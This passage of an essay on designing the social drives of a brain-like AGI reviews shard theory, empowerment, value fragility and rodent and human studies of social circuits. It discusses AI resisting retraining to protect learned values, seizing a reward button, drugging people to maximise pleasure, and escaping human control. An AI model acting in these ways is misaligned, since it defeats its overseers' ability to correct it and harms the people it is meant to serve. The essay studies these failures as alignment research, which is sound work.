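The pessimist gives in too easily, because there may be no safe level of sympathy between too little and too much. Suppose the AI could also help an unpopular man, which would earn it no admiration. Helping would give him 10 units of pleasure and take 3 units of effort from the AI, so the AI will do it only if its sympathy weight w is above 0.3. With the original drug, values of w between 0.3 and 0.64 are safe, because the AI is kind enough to help the man and too proud to drug anybody. But the new drug lowers the upper limit to 0.06, so any AI with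 enough sympathy to help the man would also prefer drugging to ordinary help.

The optimist also argues that humans have both drives and don't force each other into pleasure machines. This is the best evidence for a workable balance, because it comes from real minds. However, nobody has ever had the power to do this to everyone, or a drug good enough to make it very tempting. The pessimist thinks humanity might eventually do it, and the optimist replies that a superintelligence would have more foresight than an uncoordinated culture. Human history so far can't settle this disagreement. It is also unclear whether approval would restrain an agent much more powerful than everyone around it.

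Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that it could still make the plan fail in practice. That seems fair, although "in practice" could include many kinds of failure. He sees the same difficulty in deciding how much an AI should care about the future. An AI that cares too much will escape human control to take charge of events, while one that cares too little won't concentrate on what matters. He tentatively believes there is a workable level in between, because some people seem to have found one.

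To aim for that medium, programmers would have to know how the strength of each drive affects an adult's character. Byrnes says nobody has a theory of this, and he plans to look for one in research on human personality.

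## The view that learning makes values tolerant of errors in the drives

Several researchers think an AI's drives needn't be exact, because learning can build decent values from drives that are only roughly right. Children's drives aren't exact either. Nobody sets their strength, and some children feel other people's pain more or care more about praise than others do, yet most grow up to treat people reasonably well.

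### Crude rewards and rich values

The best-known version of this view is shard theory, which Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, set out in 2022. It starts from the symbol grounding problem. Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that this problem probably prevents the genome from containing a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.

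Yet people fear death and care about friends and justice. If the genome can't install these values, people must acquire them during life, starting from only crude rewards.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example of how this could happen. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward. In a step called credit assignment, your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, you have a "shard", a learned influence on your decisions that becomes active in certain situations. This one makes you seek out your friends and try to cheer them up.

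On this account, a modest error in the reward might do little harm. Suppose the reward for a smile were a third too weak, and a portrait sometimes set it off. Visits to the friend would still bring more reward than visits to the portrait, so a friendship shard would still form, though more slowly.

Turner's starting point may be too strong. One reader objected that the genome could encode something like a handful of pictures of trees, and later connect a circuit to whichever neurons responded to them most strongly. Byrnes's proposed circuit for reading other people's feelings also uses innate cues to reach learned concepts. If brains do this often, human values depend on more specific innate machinery than Turner supposed, and an engineer who supplied only crude rewards would leave some of it out.

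Byrnes agrees that learning supplies most of the detail. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics, he guessed that it would take thousands of lines of informal code to describe the human reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes and wants. By this estimate, each line describing the drives influences a thousand or more lines describing desires, so one bad line could do a lot of damage. An optimist could take the same estimate to mean that nearly all of an adult's desires come from experience.

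*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with what psychologists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a particular cue. But the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations that produced them. For example, someone who reads a book about factory farming may give up meat at home, at work and on holiday all at once. If one idea can change that many habits, a mistaken idea can too, so errors won't necessarily stay small and separate.

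### Why an agent might not chase its reward

A learner that keeps visiting the same café will eventually value it at whatever reward it brings, so a lasting error in the reward becomes a lasting error in the value. Turner replies that an agent chooses where to go.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that many researchers wrongly expect training to produce an agent that wants reward. In this view, reward happens to an agent and strengthens the thoughts that came before it. When you eat pizza with friends, those thoughts are mostly about the friends, the shop and the slice in front of you, so you come to want pizza and company. You would come to want reward itself mainly if you had been thinking about reward when you took the bite.

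He applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts the robot was having at the time, which were about rubbish. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes how it thinks. It could seize the button and press it all day, but nothing in its training has made it care about the button.

The rule for the café shows how this could protect the robot from a mistake in its reward function. Suppose the robot has binned rubbish ten times for a reward of 1 each time, so it values this at about 0.65. By mistake, the reward function would give it 10 for pressing its own button. It has never pressed the button and values pressing it at 0, so it keeps binning rubbish and the mistake does no harm. But a single accidental press would raise that value to 1, and the robot would then prefer the button.

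Much depends on the first press of the reward button, so Turner would keep the button away from a young AI until it can predict what pressing would do to it. After that, he expects the AI to protect itself. If it wants rubbish in bins and foresees that pressing would make it stop caring about rubbish, then pressing is a bad plan by its present values. He thinks most people don't try to stimulate their reward circuits directly for the same reason. For example, someone who loves dogs doesn't want to stop loving them.

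Some mathematical theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually maximise its reward, but Turner points out that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, and an enormously rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, you would eventually learn to go there and take it. He also notes that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but didn't produce people who want that above everything else.

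It is less clear how much of this applies to a brain-like AGI. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay is about model-free methods, which adjust behaviour after a reward without using a model of the world to predict results. A brain-like AGI would have such a model, so it could read about the button in a manual and expect a reward of 10 without ever pressing it. Whether it then pressed the button would depend on its critic, which would favour pressing if it rated plans by expected reward, but might not if it rated them by what the AI had already learned to like. Turner thinks the main lessons carry over to AIs that plan, but that their design will affect which values they develop.

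He also admits that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

Even if Turner is right, an agent that protects its values also protects the bad ones. Protecting them makes the agent tolerant of errors that come late, but it also makes early errors harder to fix. If a faulty detector taught an AI to care about dolls during its first month, the AI would have a reason to resist retraining after its programmers repaired the detector, just as the AI with the bank-balance drive had a reason to keep that drive. Pope remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse.

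### Keeping people's options open

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI and runs a startup, thinks most human values come from something even simpler, a general drive to have many options. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he traces the wish for knowledge, status, money and even fun to this drive, together with curiosity, which serves it.

The term comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) so that engineers wouldn't have to design a new objective for every task. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next:

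empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's actions and S is the state of the world afterwards (the original version used what the agent senses). I is the mutual information between them, or how much you learn about one from knowing the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When each action has only one possible result, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent in the middle of a room that can step in four directions or stay put can reach five squares, which gives it about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, or about 1.6 bits, and locked in a cupboard it can reach only one, or 0 bits.

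Cannell argues that evolution almost had to produce something like this. A human brain goes through about 100 billion of its fastest cycles by age 32, and no brain could plan its descendants that far ahead. But having more options helps with almost any distant goal, so brains could evolve to find options rewarding instead. He makes exceptions for sex and for the love and empathy that tie people to family and allies.

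If Cannell is right, an AI wouldn't need to know in detail what people value. It could try to increase their options and let them choose for themselves. He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in a simple grid world, in which a helper knew nothing about the goals of the agent it was helping. The helper opened a door for the agent and got out of its way. With a shorter planning horizon, though, the helper blocked the agent from entering a tunnel where it would have had fewer options.

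Byrnes objected that the concept is hard to apply outside familiar cases. He has no idea, for example, how he would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He also worried that an AI which wanted people to have options wouldn't want them to use any up. People who spend money on a party have less afterwards, so the AI might prefer to change them into people who never want parties.

Cannell answered that the AI could aim at people's options on a fixed date, say in 2048, and then not care how they used them in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would solve that problem. But the AI could still change people before 2048 in ways that gave them more options and less of what they now care about, such as friendship. In Byrnes's example, a system of automatic contracts might coordinate people better than trust does, and an AI that saw this might remove their capacity for trust. To prevent such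 changes, Cannell would add a model of what people want in the short term and a strict definition of the humanity whose options count. That seems sensible, but it requires some of the detailed knowledge of human values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about which human drives are innate. Cannell thinks a baby learns to control its limbs and its parents by the same general process, and that the desire for status grows out of this. Byrnes thinks status has its own innate drive. He points out that people seek revenge because they crave it, sometimes sacrificing everything else they want, and not because they have worked out that a vengeful reputation is useful. Cannell accepts that anger and altruism have innate circuits, but thinks there are fewer such circuits than Byrnes supposes.

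Cannell's view therefore tolerates only some errors. An AI could be wrong about our taste in music or our plans for retirement and do no harm, so long as it left those choices to us. But it must not be wrong about whose options it is increasing. In his design, a selfish AI and an altruistic one differ mainly in whether the calculation includes the AI's own future or other people's. Both would start by gathering power, so he doubts that anyone could tell them apart by their words or actions. He has also said that the circuit for altruism is probably more fragile than the general drive for options, which would make the most important drive to get right one of the harder ones.

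### Absorbing values from other people

An AI might also pick up decent values from the people around it, whatever its drives. One reader suggested a version of this to Byrnes, based on the work of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks people absorb many of their tools of thought from their culture. On the reader's account, babies learn that hidden objects still exist because they live among adults who take this for granted, not because anyone rewards them for it. Kindness might spread the same way. If so, an error in the drives wouldn't matter much, because kindness would depend little on them.

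Byrnes doubted the example, because newly hatched chicks that have never met another animal behave as though hidden objects still exist. His main objection was that there is no culture where people are kind only because being unkind has never occurred to them. People have the option of being unkind every time they meet someone, and whether they choose it depends on what they want.

He thinks people imitate others because they want to. If you see somebody take an apple from a cupboard, you may go to the same cupboard, but only if you already wanted an apple. If all the popular children take up skateboarding, you may start to want a skateboard, but that desire depends on a social drive, as Bob's pride in knowing about wine did. The reader accepted the general point, but still thought that early imitation might shape how the social drives develop.

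Byrnes seems right that learning what people do is different from wanting to do it. But culture still matters a great deal once an AI has a drive such as Approval Reward. The AI might learn an honour code from a community of scientists and a quite different one from a gang. A good community might also make up for a drive that was somewhat too weak by praising honesty more often, though this couldn't work for an AI that didn't care about praise.

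Another commenter hoped that an AI trained among other agents, in dealings where both sides could gain, would learn to accommodate them. Byrnes replied with the example of brewers and their yeast. A brewer learns what yeast needs and takes good care of it, and both benefit, but the brewer doesn't feel kindly towards the yeast and would throw it out if a better way of making beer came along.

### When a small error could ruin everything

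Eliezer Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morals reliably and in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". His view still allows for a good future that belongs to creatures unlike us. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they would gladly love strange and alien minds, but they fear a future with nobody in it worth loving.

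Yudkowsky's favourite example is boredom. An AI that wanted people or other minds to have wonderful experiences, but didn't mind repetition, could find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. *In Praise of Boredom* puts boredom beside sympathy and consciousness at the top of a short list of things whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. Yudkowsky adds that if an alien species had evolved just those few, we might even want to be friends with them. So even on his view, some parts of human value matter far more than others.

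A toy formula shows what he may have in mind. Let p be the share of the future's resources that goes into pleasant experiences, and v the share that goes into variety. Suppose the worth of the future is

worth = p^0.9 × v^0.1

The best division is then 90% for pleasure and 10% for variety. An AI that gave variety half the correct weight would divide the resources 95 to 5, and the future would lose only about 2% of its worth. An AI that didn't value variety at all would put everything into pleasure. Then v would be 0, and the future would be worth nothing no matter how much pleasure it contained.

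This result depends on multiplying the components together. If variety were added to the total instead, leaving it out would lose only its own contribution. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth, or whether either is close. But the example shows how getting a component's strength wrong could be harmless even if omitting the component would make the future worthless. It also suggests an answer to the objection that people's values differ too, yet most of us don't think a future shaped by a stranger's values would be worthless. Perhaps most people have all the important components and differ mainly in how strong each one is.

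Some readers thought boredom was a poor example, because any capable agent has to explore. A gold-mining AI that only ever dug in one place would find little gold. This is true of an AI that still has something to find out, but once it had found the best mine, or the best experience, it would have no more reason to explore, while people would still get bored. Byrnes thinks people find boredom unpleasant in itself, as part of their innate curiosity.

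The two sides mean different things by "small error". Turner and Pope's account is about errors in the reward function, such as a reward that is too weak or sometimes fires in response to a portrait, and how much they change what the agent comes to want. Yudkowsky means a difference in the final values of an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future, and asks how much worse that future would be. Cannell treats errors about what people want as harmless, provided the AI is increasing the right people's options.

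Turner and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right. Learning might make up for most errors in the drives, but one of the others might remove something essential to a good future, so an engineer would want to know which errors learning can make up for.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a related argument. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), it is hard to predict what a mind will want in new conditions from how evolution or training produced it. Someone who knew only that evolution favours descendants would not have predicted that humans would want ice cream, or sex with contraception. Hanson disputes the argument, and his title suggests he does so because such reasoning could seem to condemn almost any change.

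Turner uses the same fact about evolution to argue that agents don't end up wanting whatever selected them. If so, errors in the reward needn't carry over into the values, and getting the reward right doesn't guarantee correct values. But the programmers of a brain-like AGI would know more than someone who knew only that evolution selects for leaving descendants, because they would have written the drives themselves. Someone who knew that people enjoy sugar and fat could have made a decent guess that they would like ice cream. The programmers would still have trouble guessing what their AI would make of things nobody had invented yet.

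### Raising an AGI in a loving family

Upbringing works on a child because the child has drives that respond to it, such as a wish to please its parents. The influence of experience therefore doesn't mean that people could simply bring up an AGI as they would a child. Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, with great love and patience, and that these attempts have often ended in serious injury to a person.

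Yudkowsky made a similar argument. An AI would become kind when people treated it kindly only if programmers wrote that response into it, and he thinks it would be easier to write an AI that was kind whatever happened. The first claim seems right, but the claim about which is easier is more doubtful. Approval Reward is a response of this sort, and Byrnes thinks copying it from humans may be more feasible than writing finished values by hand.

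Jilk and colleagues expect social drives to be essential to an AI's development. They propose a more careful version, in which engineers install human-like drives before the family takes over. Byrnes thinks this would probably work, but he doubts that it is practical. An AI that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain could live through 20 years in about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people, who can't talk any faster, the conversations would take about 208 days, and a rival company that skipped them would have finished long before. Several copies of the AI could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned, which would help. Byrnes would rather have the AI learn mostly from videos, with programmers choosing which people in them it admires.

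Byrnes also doubts that the results of a good childhood would last. A brain-like AGI would keep learning from the adult world after it left home. Suppose a loving family has taught an AI to value honesty at 1, but its reward function gives it nothing for being honest in the outside world. Under the rule used in the café example, that value falls to about 0.35 after ten honest acts and to about 0.005 after fifty. Similarly, children who behave one way at home may behave differently after some years in a distant city. Byrnes therefore suggests starting from the assumption that childhood makes no lasting difference, and that an adult AI's values depend on its drives and the world it lives in.

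He considers this only a starting point. People from different cultures continue to have different ideas of a good life, and children from the worst orphanages can suffer lasting harm. An AI might also do something irreversible before the adult world had time to change it. Software is also easier to edit than a brain, so an AI could make its childhood desires permanent.

This last possibility is close to what Turner expects. If an AI protects the values it already has, the fifty honest acts may never weaken its honesty, because the AI will avoid situations that would weaken it, or stop learning from them. A good childhood would then be very valuable, but a childhood with slightly wrong drives would be a serious problem, because the AI would protect whatever values it had learned.

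### What each view predicts

These views imply different outcomes for a person or an animal whose social drives are missing or unusually weak. If people absorb kindness from their culture as they absorb facts, somebody without compassion who grew up in a kind family should turn out kind. Byrnes expects such a person to fully understand kindness but not be moved by it. Under shard theory, other rewards, such as those for company and praise, might still build much the same value. Cannell would expect the person to be as curious and ambitious as anyone else and to lack only concern for others.

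They also differ about adopted children. If upbringing has a lasting effect on values, these children should still resemble their adoptive parents as adults, but Byrnes expects most of the resemblance to fade. Evidence that genes influence adult values wouldn't refute shard theory, since genes could act through crude rewards, but it would count against any account in which the drives hardly matter.

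Experimenters can change an artificial agent's reward and leave everything else alone. If Turner is right, an agent that has learned one goal should often keep it when the reward changes, at least if it can avoid the experiences that would retrain it, and it should seldom interfere with the reward signal for its own sake. If values follow rewards, the agent's behaviour should match the faulty reward more closely as training continues.

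Yudkowsky's thesis is harder to test, because it concerns a future that no experiment can produce. But experimenters can test part of it by checking whether an error that does little harm while an agent is weak does much more harm when the agent becomes more skilled or has more options. On the tolerant view, the harm should instead stay roughly in proportion to the error.

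## What people and animals with altered social drives show

If social motives come from innate circuits, changing a circuit should change the motive, even in an animal that grew up normally. Researchers can test this in rodents by killing, silencing or switching on particular cells. In people, they have to rely on studies of disease, twins and adoption, and on an experiment with children from Romanian orphanages. The same evidence also bears on the claim that small changes in these circuits have large effects. This second claim would matter more to an engineer, but it has less support.

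### Mice that attack pups and mice that care for them

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females usually look after them. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, found that males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. But shortly before their own litters were due, none attacked and half behaved like parents, and by day 25 all of them did. The attacks stopped before the litters arrived, so the males can't have learned to stop by living with their young.

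Virgin males seem to already have the circuit for caring for pups. Wu and colleagues tested 11 virgin males that lacked a working vomeronasal organ, which detects certain chemical signals from other animals. These males attacked pups much less than 17 normal ones did, and many of them looked after the pups instead.

The team then looked for the cells responsible and found a group in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, that produce a small signalling protein called galanin. They injected a virus that made only these cells produce a toxin, which killed about 60% of them on average. They compared 15 virgin females that had lost more than half of these cells with 15 virgin controls. The females with the losses cared for pups much less, and some attacked them. Only 2 of 14 males with similar losses cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Killing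 a similar number of neighbouring cells of another type made no difference.

Switching the cells on had the opposite effect. In six virgin males, the researchers shone light on the galanin cells whenever a male touched a pup with its snout. The light prevented an attack in 16 of 18 trials, and the males often groomed the pups. Without the light, the same mice attacked in 18 of 19 trials.

This is about as direct as evidence for an innate social circuit gets, since the same cells are needed for the behaviour and can also produce part of it. But it doesn't show that small changes have large effects. The females that lost fewer than half of their galanin cells went on caring for pups. A toy example shows how that could happen. Suppose a virgin female cares for a pup whenever her care signal is stronger than her attack signal. Her attack signal is 5, and her care signal starts at 10 and falls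 in proportion to the cells she loses. After losing 40% of them, her care signal is 6 and she still cares for the pup. After losing 60%, it is 4 and she attacks. The first 40% makes no visible difference, and the next 20% reverses her behaviour. (Real females were less tidy. The correlation between the cells they had left and the time they spent on pups was only 0.46.)

If this is roughly right, the size of an error matters less than how close the system already was to the point where its behaviour flips. An engineer who tested a drive at full strength and at 60% could conclude that it hardly needed tuning, even though the system might behave very differently at 40%.

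Some of the virgin females went beyond losing interest in pups and attacked them, apparently because the galanin cells had been holding back a circuit for attack. Mothers and fathers with the same damage neglected pups but never attacked them, and Wu and colleagues infer that mating suppresses the attack circuit by some other route. Parents therefore have two safeguards against killing pups, while virgin females have only one. An engineer who leaves out a drive that looks merely pleasant may likewise be removing the only restraint on another drive.

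Similar circuits can do different things in different species, so an engineer can't assume that a circuit found in one will have the same effect in another. In *Male-predominant galanin mediates androgen-dependent aggressive chases in medaka*, Yamashita, Takeuchi and colleagues (2020) found that in medaka, a small fish, almost only males have galanin cells in the same region. Males that couldn't make galanin chased other males far less. Galanin therefore promotes aggression in medaka, although it marks the cells for parental care in mice. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that the galanin cells in mice combine inputs from many brain areas and coordinate the movements, motivation and hormones involved in parenting, so anyone copying the drive would have to copy those connections too.

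### The need for company

Mice also have a drive to be with other mice, and it behaves much like hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found one group of cells in the preoptic area that becomes active when a mouse is alone and another that becomes active when it rejoins others.

In a preprint of the same work, Liu and colleagues (2023) report keeping adult female mice alone for up to five days and then measuring how much time each spent with a former cage mate. Longer isolation produced a stronger rebound. Switching on the isolation cells in mice that already had company made them seek more of it. Mice also avoided the chamber where the cells were switched on, which suggests that the state is unpleasant. Silencing the cells after isolation weakened the rebound.

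The preprint also compared six strains of laboratory mouse. Two showed little or no rebound, three showed a moderate rebound, and one showed a strong rebound. All had lived in similar cages, so the difference is probably mostly genetic. But laboratory strains differ in many genes, so the comparison doesn't show whether a small genetic change would have been enough to cause the difference.

Mice's drive for company depends on touch. According to Harvard University's *Dulac Lab Identifies “Loneliness” Neurons in the Hypothalamus*, seeing, hearing and smelling other mice did not satisfy isolated mice, but spending time in cloth-lined tunnels reduced their social rebound. In the wild, soft contact almost always comes from another mouse, so it could evolve as a cue for company, but in the laboratory the cloth provided soft contact without another mouse. The same kind of error would let an AI satisfy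 a drive for human happiness with the smiling faces of drugged people.

Needing company is also different from caring about one's companions. These experiments give no evidence that an isolated mouse cares how its cage mate feels.

*Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025) describes experiments on preoptic cells that are active when isolated female mice meet another female. Temporarily silencing the cells made the mice investigate each other less. Killing the cells reduced mounting but not social investigation. Perhaps other cells take over when the loss is permanent, or perhaps the procedure left enough of the original cells alive. Either way, someone who had only tried killing the cells would have concluded that they don't matter for social investigation.

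### Voles with an extra receptor and voles without one

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while their close relatives, meadow voles, mostly don't. For years this difference was the favourite example of how a tiny change in the brain can transform a social motive.

In male prairie voles, pair bonding depends on vasopressin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. Prairie voles have many more vasopressin receptors than meadow voles in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system. Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into this region in 11 male meadow voles, which roughly tripled the number of receptors there (*Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, 2004). Each male spent 24 hours with a female and then three hours in a cage where he could choose between her and a stranger. All 11 spent more time huddled with their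 partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of 20 controls, which is about what chance would produce.

So changing the activity of one gene in one part of the brain changed whom adult meadow voles preferred to be with. This is limited evidence that social preferences are sensitive to small changes, because tripling the number of receptors isn't a small change and some of the untreated voles already preferred their partner. The gene's effect also depended on a type of dopamine receptor that both species already have. When the team blocked that receptor, the preference vanished. Lim and colleagues say that a single gene doesn't control complex social behaviour alone and has to act within existing circuits.

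The treated male voles became faithful partners but not devoted fathers, although a person might think of the two as one quality. In a test with six animals from each group, the treated males approached pups sooner, but they didn't retrieve them faster or spend more time in contact with them.

Drugs that block the receptor for oxytocin, the other famous vole hormone, stop prairie voles from bonding, and many researchers concluded that bonding needs the receptor. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by creating three lines of voles with different mutations, none of which ever had a working receptor. They tested the lines in different laboratories. After a week together, males and females from all three lines preferred their partners. They also cared for their pups, but when mothers lacked the receptor,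 fewer pups survived to weaning and the survivors weighed less.

Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations. The drugs may have affected another receptor as well. Oxytocin can act through the vasopressin receptor, which may serve the same function. The brain may also have compensated during development, because these voles lacked the oxytocin receptor from conception, whereas the drug studies blocked it suddenly in adults. The team found no rise in oxytocin or vasopressin but couldn't rule out subtler changes.

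Later tests found that losing the oxytocin receptor did matter. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, gave the voles less time to bond. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours together and normal males after five days, but voles without the receptor didn't. The difference disappeared after one day for females and seven days for males. Even then, females without the receptor were friendlier than normal females to strange males they met when their partner was absent.

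*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) found that females without the receptor did prefer their partner after six hours. After five days, all ten normal males preferred their partner, but of the nine males without the receptor, five preferred their partner and three strongly preferred a stranger. The two studies' results for females differ, although the teams overlapped and used the same mutation. With groups this small, it is hard to say which result is right. Both studies found that the bond usually forms without the receptor, but less reliably or more slowly.

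Friendship seems to be less robust to the loss of the oxytocin receptor. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* reports that female voles without the receptor struggle to make friends with other females and quickly lose track of their friends in a group. They are still sociable, but show little preference for particular companions.

Upbringing may also affect how much the receptor matters. Barrett, Arambula and Young (2015), in *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation*, took female vole pups from the nest for three hours a day during their first two weeks. As adults, these females were worse at forming a preference for their partner. Those with more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system, huddled with their partner more. This is only a correlation, but it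 suggests that voles may need these receptors more after early isolation.

### People who know the rules and aren't moved by them

Nobody can do such experiments on people. The closest natural case is psychopathy, a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. (Byrnes says "sociopath" for roughly the same people.) *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain* (Jeremy Coid and colleagues, 2009) assessed 638 adults and estimated that 0.6% were psychopathic. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Ana Sanz-García and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of 11,497 people and found a rate of 4.5% overall, but 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. The rate depends on the cutoff, because people's scores vary continuously.

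If Byrnes's account is right, such people will understand morality without being moved by it. Psychologists have tested this understanding by asking people to tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. A moral wrong would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with ten other patients there. The psychopathic patients treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs. This suggests that they didn't understand the distinction, though they may have been condemning everything to impress the staff.

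In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs, so that the prisoners couldn't look good by condemning all of them. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he identified the wrongs, but some components of the score did. Psychopathic offenders' understanding of moral wrongs may therefore be imperfect, but their main deficit seems to lie elsewhere.

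In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands touching lovingly, hurting or rejecting each other. The offenders showed less activity in regions that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked the men to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference shrank considerably. Some of the brain processes for sharing feelings may therefore work in these men but seldom start without prompting, which is roughly what one would expect if something like the attention reflex in Byrnes's proposed circuit were weak. But even if the scans show that a man can share a victim's pain when asked, he may still not care about it.

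Byrnes's list of people with unusual social drives includes both psychopathic and autistic people, but the two groups differ. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Alice Jones and colleagues compared 96 boys. Boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but cared less about people they might hurt. Autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking, but they cared about others' feelings as much as boys in the comparison group did. The ability to read people can therefore vary separately from concern for them.

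### A woman without an amygdala

Patient SM lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare genetic disease. The amygdala helps attach fear and other reactions to what a person perceives. For *The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011), Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop with snakes and spiders and to a haunted house, and showed her frightening films. She said she hated snakes but held one for over three minutes, and nothing the researchers tried frightened her.

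She also lets strangers come unusually close. *Personal space regulation by the human amygdala* (Kennedy et al., 2009) reports that when asked to stop a stranger at a comfortable distance, she let the person come within 0.34 metres on average, compared with 0.76 metres for 20 other people. She knew that other people want more room than she does, but she didn't feel the discomfort that normally makes people keep their distance.

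But SM isn't callous. In *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* (2006), by Daniel Tranel and colleagues, two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition found her resilient and even heroic. She kept her affection and concern for others despite losing a whole structure that deals with emotion. These feelings therefore don't depend only on the amygdala, at least in someone like her, whose damage probably developed in childhood and whose brain had years to adjust.

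*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein et al., 2013) reports that SM and two other patients with the same disease all panicked when they breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocating. Of 12 healthy people, 3 panicked. Fear of suffocation therefore doesn't seem to need the amygdala, although fear of snakes does.

The two other patients, identical twins with much the same lesion, show how much the effects of similar damage can vary. Benjamin Becker and colleagues found in *Fear processing and social networking in the absence of a functional amygdala* (2012) that only one twin could recognise frightened faces, and only she had a social circle of normal size. Parts of her cortex responded unusually strongly to frightened faces and may have taken over some of the amygdala's work. Such patients are very rare, and conclusions based on only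 three of them call for caution.

### Twins and adopted children

Twin studies measure ordinary variation in drives rather than the effects of damage. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that differ between people. If a trait correlates at 0.5 between identical twins and at 0.3 between fraternal twins, the simplest method puts its heritability at twice the difference, or 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation between people. The remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation comes from the family environment they share, and the rest of the variation comes from experiences they don't share and measurement error.

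Lior Abramson and colleagues combined the twin studies of empathy in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020). Heritability was about 48% for sharing or caring about others' feelings and about 27% for understanding them, and family environment mattered only for understanding. One would expect this pattern if the caring comes from innate drives and the understanding from learning.

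Genes matter even more at the callous extreme. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (Viding et al., 2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of twins. Genes accounted for 81% of the difference between children who were both antisocial and callous and other children. For antisocial children who weren't callous, genes accounted for 30%, and family environment mattered about as much.

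Family influence on antisocial behaviour also seems to fade with age, as Byrnes would expect. In *Genetic and environmental influences on antisocial behavior* (2002), Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies and found that shared family environment accounted for 20% of the variation among children, 16% among adolescents and 9% among adults.

These findings don't prove that the genes act through circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The genes could equally act through the cortex, or through crude rewards, as shard theory allows. Heritability also doesn't measure how large a difference in the brain produces a given difference in behaviour, so these studies can't settle how sensitive social motives are to differences in the brain. The results cover only the range of upbringings in the sample, which for most twins means ordinary homes.

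An adoption study suggests that upbringing can make up for some of the inherited risk. In *Heritable and nonheritable pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviors* (2016), Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children. Toddlers whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, even though they had little or no contact with their birth mothers. But the birth mother's history made much less difference if the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. This gives some hope that good training could compensate for a slightly weak drive in an AI. But the children were very young, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit will last. They also presumably enjoyed the praise, so the benefit may have depended on another innate drive that was working normally.

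### Children raised in institutions

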